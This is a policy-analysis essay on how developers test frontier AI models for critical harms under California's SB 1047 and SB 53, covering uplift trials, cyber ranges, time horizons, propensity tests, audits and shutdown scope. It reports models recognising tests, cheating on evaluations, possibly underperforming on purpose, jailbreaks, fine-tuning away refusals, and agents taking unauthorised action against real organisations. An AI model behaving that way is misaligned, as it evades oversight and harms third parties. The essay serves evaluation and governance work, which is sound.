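A tester starts from one clause of the definition and writes a threat scenario, a short account of who attacks, with what skills and money, and how the attack leads to the harm. The tester then lists the steps in the scenario and marks those that a model could carry out or help with. For each marked step, the tester looks for a stand-in, a harmless task that needs the same ability. The table does this for SB 1047's kinds of critical harm, except the open-ended clause on comparable harms.

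| Kind of harm | Threat scenario | Steps where a model could matter | Stand-in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A person with little training tries to make a biological weapon | Planning; solving problems in the laboratory | Questions about laboratory problems; trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work |
| Cyberattacks | A small criminal group attacks a power company | Getting into the network; taking control of it | Attacking a simulated company network |
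| Autonomous crime | An agent doing an ordinary job commits a serious crime that nobody asked for | Working for days without help; choosing to break the rules | Long tasks with no human help; simulated jobs that offer a chance to break the rules |

A model's help adds much more risk at some steps of an attack than at others. Suppose an attack has four steps, and someone working without the model has a 90%, 50%, 10% and 50% chance of completing each one after completing those before it. Their chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.25%. If the model raises their chance of completing the third step from 10% to 40%, their overall chance rises to 9%, four times as high. If it instead makes the first step certain, their overall chance rises only to 2.5%. Testers should therefore concentrate on the steps that stop most people. A model that provides detailed information about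 a weapon can add little risk if attackers usually fail for reasons other than lack of knowledge.

Test results also depend on who plays the attacker. The model could make the most difference to a small group with some scientific training, since a complete novice may fail even with excellent advice and a well-funded laboratory may not need any. But such groups are hard to recruit for an experiment.

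### Biology questions and uplift trials

The cheapest way to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon is to ask it questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions, using both text and images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

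That result is directly relevant to SB 53, which covers "expert-level" help with a weapon. But a high score doesn't show that a novice could use the answers, because he would also have to know what to ask, obtain materials and do delicate work by hand. Question sets also don't measure what agents can build. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has therefore examined whether coding agents can recreate specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools provides less protection than it seems to.

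An uplift trial comes closer to the legal question of whether the model made the difference. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do. The second group represents what would have happened without the model.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked participants to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need stricter protections, so it released the model with them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully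 help novices develop such weapons.

A score 2.5 times as high does not mean that an attack is 2.5 times as likely to succeed, because a plan could earn most of the marks and still fail at one impossible step. The courts' "but-for" test depends on the chance of success, which a planning trial can't supply.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices to attempt physical laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks resembled the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. Pooling the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered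 novices' chances or more than doubled them. A civil court might hold a developer responsible if its model more than doubled the chance of success.

This uncertainty is hard to avoid when so few people succeed. A trial needs roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6% to 12%. By the time researchers have recruited them, run the trial and analysed the results, the developer has probably replaced the model. The 2026 results describe models from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about the models on sale now.

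The law also affects what the comparison group may use. SB 53 does not count foundation models as public sources, so a trial designed around it should bar the comparison group from using any of them, including the AI summaries in search engines. Under SB 1047, the group could have used any model too small for the bill to cover. Neither version of the trial tests a determined group that practises for a year.

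### Simulated company networks

To test a model's hacking ability, testers can let it attack a computer network they built for the purpose. AISI used to rely mainly on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model exploits a security flaw to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and left out defensive monitoring. AISI moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks designed around particular risks.

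One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Ranges of this kind had planted weaknesses, and AISI had not yet added active defenders, defensive software or penalties for setting off alarms.

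AISI's next step was Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections and automated protection on its machines. The model's only instruction is to take administrative control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

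A jump from no successes to all successes may overstate the difference between the models, because a small improvement at the one step where the older model got stuck could produce the whole change. A graded set of tasks measures the difference better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on 226 challenges based on real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), which is a large but less abrupt increase.

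Cyber ranges test whether a model can take control of computers. These tests are relevant to the part of SB 1047's definition of critical harm that covers attacks on critical infrastructure, and to SB 53's category of cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The damage from an attack would depend on what the computers run and how quickly people respond, and Zero Energy had no human security team to respond.

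### Long autonomous tasks

To commit a serious crime with little supervision, a model must be able to work for a long time without help. METR measures this ability by a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is based on how long the task takes people. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average.

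The calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success completes 6.75-hour tasks 80% of the time, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An attacker who can easily retry might accept 50% reliability, while one who will be caught after the first mistake needs closer to 99%. The developer should therefore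 choose which figure to use based on the scenario.

The estimates become less certain as models improve. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to set an upper limit. METR's new tasks are partly a response to this problem.

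Time horizons are also measured on tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR staff asked models to invent new evaluations, they judged none of the results useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, in real work, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although that was twice the March figure. Those tasks are about a tenth as long as METR's 27-hour figure. The two organisations used different tasks and perhaps different models, but a developer should not assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can dependably carry out criminal activity for 27 hours.

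A model that can't complete any task longer than a few minutes is unlikely to carry out a week-long fraud by itself. As models become able to complete longer tasks, developers can no longer rely on this argument and need evidence about how the model is likely to behave.

### Tests of what a model does unasked

Propensity tests measure how often a model does something harmful that nobody requested, whereas capability tests show what it can do when asked. In a propensity test, a tester gives the model an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, adds a rule or an obstacle, and counts how often the model breaks the rule to finish the job. These tests are relevant to SB 1047's clause on autonomous crime and to the loss-of-control provisions in SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act. They matter less for misuse, where the harmful intention comes from the user.

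In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it gets from someone else. By contrast, OpenAI found in its own tests that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

Both findings may be correct, because a model can behave better on average and worse in one kind of situation. Critical harms are more likely to come from rare, severe cases than from average behaviour, so a developer that reports only the average could miss the behaviour that matters most under the law.

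Measuring rare behaviour also takes many test runs. If a model breaks no rules in 1,000 runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. In a service that handles a million agent tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 3,000 violations daily. Testers can find violations in fewer runs by concentrating on situations where they are likely, but then the measured rate no longer describes ordinary use.

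The hardest problem is that the model may recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a simulation may not do so outside it. Hiding the test is difficult. When AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of its research activities, despite AISI's initial attempts to prevent this. Experiments on whether models interfere with their own shutdown have the same weakness.

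### Running the tests

Before running a test, the developer should decide what result would count as dangerous. Once a score has come in and a release date is close, it is easy to find reasons to dismiss the score. The developer also needs to plan what it will do if the model crosses the threshold, because this can happen sooner than expected. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Partial progress can give an earlier warning. On The Last Ones, a count of completed steps would show a model getting close well before it finished the attack.

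The threshold should specify the number of test runs. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures do not show that it lacks the ability. The tester needs 29 runs to bring the chance of missing the ability below 5%. An attacker with a stolen or unprotected model could try far more times.

Testers then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give the model suitable tools, improve its instructions and let it work for as long as an attacker would. Computing limits greatly affect the results, as AISI found when it raised them in its own tests. In work covered by Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI measured hacking ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy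 range used 73.1 million. The earlier limit would have stopped that run after about 3% of its work, and the tester would probably have recorded a failure.

Even a careful test may understate what a model can do, because someone may later find better tools or instructions for it. A model could also do badly on purpose if it recognises the test. Scores can also be too high, because a model that gets the answer by a shortcut has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the records of individual runs, especially those with surprising results.

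The next step is to compare the model with and without safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the model's rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a useful improvement, but a persistent attacker can rephrase a refused request. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may close the account after the third one, so a good safeguard test covers whole campaigns by skilled attackers as well as single requests. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method that produces widely reusable ways around even the best-defended systems.

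Testing a model without safeguards is dangerous because its least restricted version runs before anyone knows what it can do. SB 1047 had to allow this, and it permitted "reasonable evaluation" before the developer had completed its assessment. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from such a test. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy.

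Developers should also test fine-tuned versions, because a small amount of extra training can remove refusals or restore knowledge the developer tried to leave out. In October 2026 AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning. A company with thousands of customers can't test every version they make, but it can fine-tune one copy to be as harmful as its fine-tuning service allows and test that. If it plans to publish the weights, the service's limits won't apply, so the test should allow for anything a capable attacker could afford.

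Finally, the developer has to repeat the tests when something important changes. SB 1047 required a fresh evaluation of capabilities and safeguards every year. At METR's rate of doubling, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, although an individual model doesn't improve just because time passes. New weights are a reason to test again, and so are new tools, larger computing budgets and weaker filters, which can make the same weights more dangerous. A developer could write these triggers into its testing procedure and keep the annual review as a minimum.

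### A cyberattack test from start to finish

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra and wants to test for critical harm from cyberattacks. In its scenario, a small criminal group with ordinary computer skills attacks a power company in California and causes $500 million of damage. The group would have to get into the company's network, take control of its office systems, reach the separate systems that run the equipment, and keep the power off long enough to do that much damage. It would also have to avoid the company's security staff throughout.

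The developer chooses the Zero Energy range as the stand-in for taking control of the office systems. Before the test, it writes down a threshold. It will treat the model as able to perform that step if the model, with safeguards off and no human help, takes over the range in at least one of ten runs for less than $10,000 a run. The developer bases the cost limit on what a small criminal group could easily pay.

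AISI's results are well above this threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 78% under the test conditions. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the developer can hardly argue that the group would lack the money or the patience.

AISI had meant the model to start outside the company's protected systems, but Help Net Security reports that a configuration error let the model reach them from the beginning, though without login details. The result therefore shows little about whether the model could break in from the internet. The range also had no industrial equipment, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons.

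Other differences would make a real attack easier. AISI did not measure how much better the model would do with guidance from a human expert, and real companies often have old, neglected systems. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warns that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

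The developer can therefore report that the model, without its safeguards, can take control of a hardened company network by itself once it can reach the internal systems. Because most of the scenario remains untested, the developer can't claim that the model can cause $500 million of damage to a power company, or assume that it would fail the untested steps. The sensible next tests are a corrected range that starts outside the network, one with human defenders, and one with simulated industrial equipment. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in its next version. The developer would also run the original test with safeguards on. A test score can't settle whether the model is "reasonably capable" of a critical harm, because that is a legal judgement.

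SB 1047 would have required the developer to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, where reasonably possible. In this example, the record should identify the exact model version, its instructions and tools, the token budget, the state of the safeguards and the network layout. It should also state the threshold and when the developer set it. The record should include the configuration error because someone who repeats the test on a corrected network may get a different result.

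The record should include every run, even those the developer leaves out of the final score. An infrastructure fault ended one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs early, so AISI reports 11 successes out of 11. Excluding that run was reasonable, but a developer that doesn't have to explain exclusions could also drop runs with unfavorable results.

Models produce different outputs each time, so a second tester should expect a similar success rate, not an identical attack. The tester would also need access to the same model, perhaps years later. The bill required developers to keep the record while the model was publicly available and for five years afterward, but it did not expressly require them to keep the model in working order.

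It also did not require developers to publish the full record. Within 30 days of first releasing the model, the developer had to send the Attorney General a statement with the outcome of its assessment and the size of the harms the model might cause. Keeping the details confidential is sensible, since a complete account of a successful attack could help real attackers, and a published test could end up in the next model's training data. But outsiders then depend on auditors and officials who can see the complete record and have the skill to repeat the test.

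## Judging whether the test results are good enough

After a developer has run and recorded its tests, it must decide whether the results justify releasing the model. SB 1047's drafters changed the legal standard for that decision twice before the bill passed, and each version would have required different evidence.

### From excluding a danger to taking reasonable care

Under the earliest version of the bill, the test was whether a developer could make a "positive safety determination" before training. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, this meant the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. In April 2024 the California Legislature renamed this a "limited duty exemption" but kept the test. The new name was more accurate because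 a developer that failed the test could still train the model but had to comply with the rest of the bill.

Few developers of a record-breaking model could have met this standard. They had to decide before training, when there was no model to test, so they would have had to rely on evidence from smaller or older models. A model that completed 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a small company, but never finished, would also have counted against them because it came close to a hazardous capability.

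By the summer, the bill instead required "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Accountants use that phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence. A developer could now rely on its safeguards, so a model with a dangerous capability could still meet the standard. But the developer needed positive evidence that the remaining risk was acceptable, and passing a weak test a few times would not have provided it.

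The version that passed in August required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, which concerns the developer's conduct more than the model. The California Legislature listed four considerations for the courts, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was better or worse than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models
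- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk.

Comparing a developer with its peers would have made it hard for the developer to defend skipping a test that all the others run, but it would have been less useful for identifying tests that the whole industry neglects.

Courts sometimes decide whether a precaution was worth taking by comparing its cost with the harm it was expected to prevent. Suppose another round of testing costs $300,000 and would cut the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would prevent $500,000 of expected damage, which is more than it costs, so skipping it looks careless. In practice, the two sides would argue mostly about how much the testing would reduce the chance of an attack.

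The final bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban did not mention whether the developer had taken care, so a developer that tested carefully but reached the wrong conclusion might still have violated it. But the largest penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

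SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a law under which companies are trusted to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. A company violates the law if it promises 300 test runs in its framework but does only 200, even if the model is harmless. If it promises ten and does ten, it has probably complied, even if ten is far too few. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company can't present those ten runs as proof of safety.

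| Standard | What the developer would need | A result that would cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early 2024: reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Evidence that the model lacks the ability, with a safety margin | A near miss |
| SB 1047, summer 2024: reasonable assurance | Positive evidence that the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place | Clean results from a test too weak to support confidence |
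| SB 1047 as passed: reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk | Records of testing and protection that a careful developer would carry out | A missing test that comparable developers run |
| SB 53: publish and follow a framework | Records showing that it did what it promised | A promised test that it did not run |

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs an attack test 300 times and the model fails every time. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which that chance equals 5%:

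p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 runs, this upper bound is about 1%. The test can't distinguish a true rate of zero from one of half a percent. If attackers made 10,000 attempts under the same conditions, a 1% rate would produce about 100 successes.

More runs lower the bound, but only in proportion to their number. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168, and three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million. So for very severe harms, a developer can't rely on repeated testing alone and also needs an argument for why the model fails, such as that there is a step it never completes.

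Small samples can also miss common behaviour. In the AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 was the model whose agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had roughly a 10% chance of missing this behaviour entirely.

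The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and they usually aren't. A tester might build 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If the ten runs of each scenario always turn out the same way, the 300 runs contain only as much information as 30, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. A broken tool or a badly worded instruction can also make every run fail for a reason unrelated to the model's ability.

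Attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so the harm depends on the most effective wording anyone finds rather than the average one. Suppose one wording in a thousand reliably gets past a model's safeguards. A test that samples wordings at random would find a success rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may find that wording within a day, use it every time and post it online.

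### Why a good result can mislead

The most familiar problem is weak elicitation, such as giving the model poor tools or too little computing power. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that results can also change with the test's format, such as when it uses multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended ones or lists the answers in a different order. A developer can check for this by varying such details and reporting the whole range of scores, and should be suspicious of a pass that depends on one version of the test.

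Test recognition is harder to correct for. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 300 propensity tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 60 runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is about 5%, not 1%. If it recognises every test, a clean result is no evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, and adding more runs does not help.

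The 80% is hard to establish. Testers can count how often the model writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test, but the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. They can also ask the model to sort records of tests from records of real use, which shows whether it can tell them apart but not whether it does so while working. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its main disagreement was that test recognition might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

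Models can also mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the company wrote to Congress that the error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked back the letter. If a model attacks because it believes nothing is real, that doesn't show it would knowingly attack a real company. But it could still do harm if an attacker told it that a real target was simulated.

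Even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, the test may differ from real use. Many safety tests send a single message and score the reply. According to Ryan, Anthropic's guidance notes that people often extract harmful information by gradually escalating their requests, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

Results also go out of date as the model changes after release. SB 1047's first standard required the developer to account for such changes in advance, whereas the final bill only required the developer's testing procedure to address them. Under SB 53, the company decides in its framework which changes require a new assessment.

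### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report contains the kind of claim a regulator might have to judge. It covers models including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased successor that the company's staff use heavily. One section assesses the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model has goals or habits its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February, and attributed the change to the recent hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

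Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that monitoring and other controls would probably stop the harm if one of these claims were wrong. But in the worst case, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected, it calls the controls only "somewhat likely" to succeed.

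Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

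METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but for a different reason. METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or to training meant to align the models. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The report's internal version included examples, withheld from the public, that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

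The reason matters because limited capability protects only temporarily. The claim described the position in July, but METR published its review on October 20. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the best models could by then complete tasks nearly twice as long as in July. Even if METR was entirely right about the earlier models, someone deciding whether to allow the next one would need new evidence.

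The three versions of SB 1047 might have treated this evidence differently. A developer could hardly claim to have reasonably excluded a danger that depends on misalignment if its report is far from adequate for ruling misalignment out. Whether Anthropic had provided reasonable assurance would be arguable, since the outside reviewer agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the support for it. Anthropic would have its best chance under the reasonable care standard, because it investigated the risk at length, published most of its reasoning and let critics examine it, though it would still have to explain the weak monitoring.

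METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

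In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had said they had not. METR had much more internal data this time. A regulator that recorded only whether METR agreed about the overall risk would have missed the disagreement about the threshold, which is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

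### Who may check

The developer does most of the checking because it has the model, the records and the staff who understand them. It also has the strongest reason to accept a favourable result. SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed. An officer who signs personally is more likely to ask what a summary leaves out before accepting it.

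Government institutes can run their own tests and have no product to sell. AISI published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour in August and a further investigation in October, alongside Anthropic's own. But AISI's independence did not make its test safe, because it had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its usual practice at the time.

Non-profit organisations such as METR work with AI companies by agreement, so a company that dislikes the terms can decline to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

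California's SB 813 creates a formal role for outside assessors, called independent verification organisations. The law takes effect on January 1 and directs the Government Operations Agency to set requirements for the assessors' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Working groups will help identify safety standards. The system is voluntary, so a developer can choose a recognised assessor, use someone else or have no outside assessment.

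Illinois's mandatory annual audits begin in 2028. SB 1047 would have given auditors access to unredacted material and required each audit report to identify any violations, assess the developer's internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have seen the full report.

A compliance audit may not include an independent assessment of the model. Under SB 53, an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without evaluating the quality of those tests. SB 1047's auditor would have had a harder job, because compliance included taking reasonable care in testing, which an auditor can't judge without examining the tests.

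### Independence and capacity

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it had to meet the rules for financial auditors.

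METR's defenders can cite Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, which reports that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from the companies for its work, although they provide access and free use of their models. They can also point out that METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including some in November, when the company was planning to sell shares to the public. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays could have fewer friends at the company than METR does and still be more reluctant to displease it, for fear of losing the contract.

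The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed and to publish its main conclusions. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

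Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A law could fix that weakness by giving auditors a right to the records and requiring that their full findings go to the state. It could still let the company keep trade secrets out of the public version.

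A legal right of access would not increase the number of people qualified to use it. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took about 11 weeks, even though it covered only one company and a few questions. Experts also move between the organizations that write the rules, enforce them and have to follow them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Strict rules against such moves would protect independence but shrink an already small group of qualified auditors.

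Even a large team could not read all the evidence. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet, and found three. While assembling material for METR, the company discovered a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged record would need about 77 working years.

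Preparing for an outside review exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. But an auditor who relies on the wider search is trusting the developer's model to detect misconduct by closely related models. The auditor could test the developer's model by planting records of known violations among the others and counting how many it finds.

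## What must stop for a model to be fully shut down

The laws and bills differ on which machines and programs a developer must stop to shut down a model. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that what a kill switch would shut off remains "dangerously unclear".

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 replicas of a model and is still training it. 600 replicas serve the public through the developer's own app and API, and 200 run on a cloud company's platform. Another 100 hold complete fine-tuned versions that the developer hosts for customers, 80 serve the developer's staff, and 20 run on customers' own hardware under licence. If the developer closes its gateway, users of the 600 public replicas and the 100 fine-tuned ones lose access within minutes, but all 1,000 replicas stay loaded and the training continues.

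### SB 1047's definition, word by word

The California Legislature defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, of a covered model that a developer controls, and of all derivatives that a developer controls. Before starting to train, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly".

The bill does not define "operation", but another clause helps clarify it. The developer's safety protocol had to set conditions on the developer's freedom to "train, operate, possess, and provide external access to" the model. If operating a model differs from possessing it, a full shutdown does not require deleting weights stored on a disk. If operating also differs from providing external access, closing the gateway is not enough. The best reading is that a model operates whenever it performs inference for anyone, including the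 developer's staff. A replica that is loaded but idle may or may not count as operating.

"Training" probably includes an unfinished run that has not yet reached 10^26 operations, because the shutdown duty applied before initial training began and would have done little good if it took effect only once the run crossed that threshold. The definition refers to "a covered model", which leaves unclear whether a developer with three covered models would have to stop them all. It probably would not, because the bill also requires developers to consider the effects of shutting down "the covered model, or particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that a shutdown applies to one model at a time.

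The definition of a derivative covers unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning. Fine-tuned copies count only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and stayed within the bill's limit on operations. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour, reaching that limit costs about $42 million, so only copies whose fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $42 million would count. If the same chip cost less than about 48 cents an hour, no fine-tuned copy would count.

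A court could partly close this gap. When a small add-on file runs on top of an unmodified copy of the original model, that copy is a derivative regardless of what the add-on cost. A complete set of new weights that was cheap to produce is harder to include. The state could argue that the new weights are a copy "combined with other software" once a customer builds them into an app, or that they are a covered model because they embody the original training run. The developer would reply that the Legislature wrote a specific rule for fine-tuning, which these arguments would make pointless.

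"Controlled by" could mean having the practical power to stop a copy or only a legal right to have somebody stop it. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that licenses a model's weights, fine-tunes them for commercial hacking work and runs the result in a rented data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its hardware. The developer therefore lacks practical control of this copy, though it might have legal control if it could end the licence and sue the firm for continuing to run the model.

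The practical reading fits the rest of the duty better, since a right to sue does not give anyone the capability to stop a model promptly. But under that reading, a developer benefits from licensing weights without keeping a way to stop their use. SB 1047 partly addressed this with a separate duty to take reasonable care that models and derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks. That duty was not limited to copies the developer controlled, so the state could have used it to challenge a careless licence.

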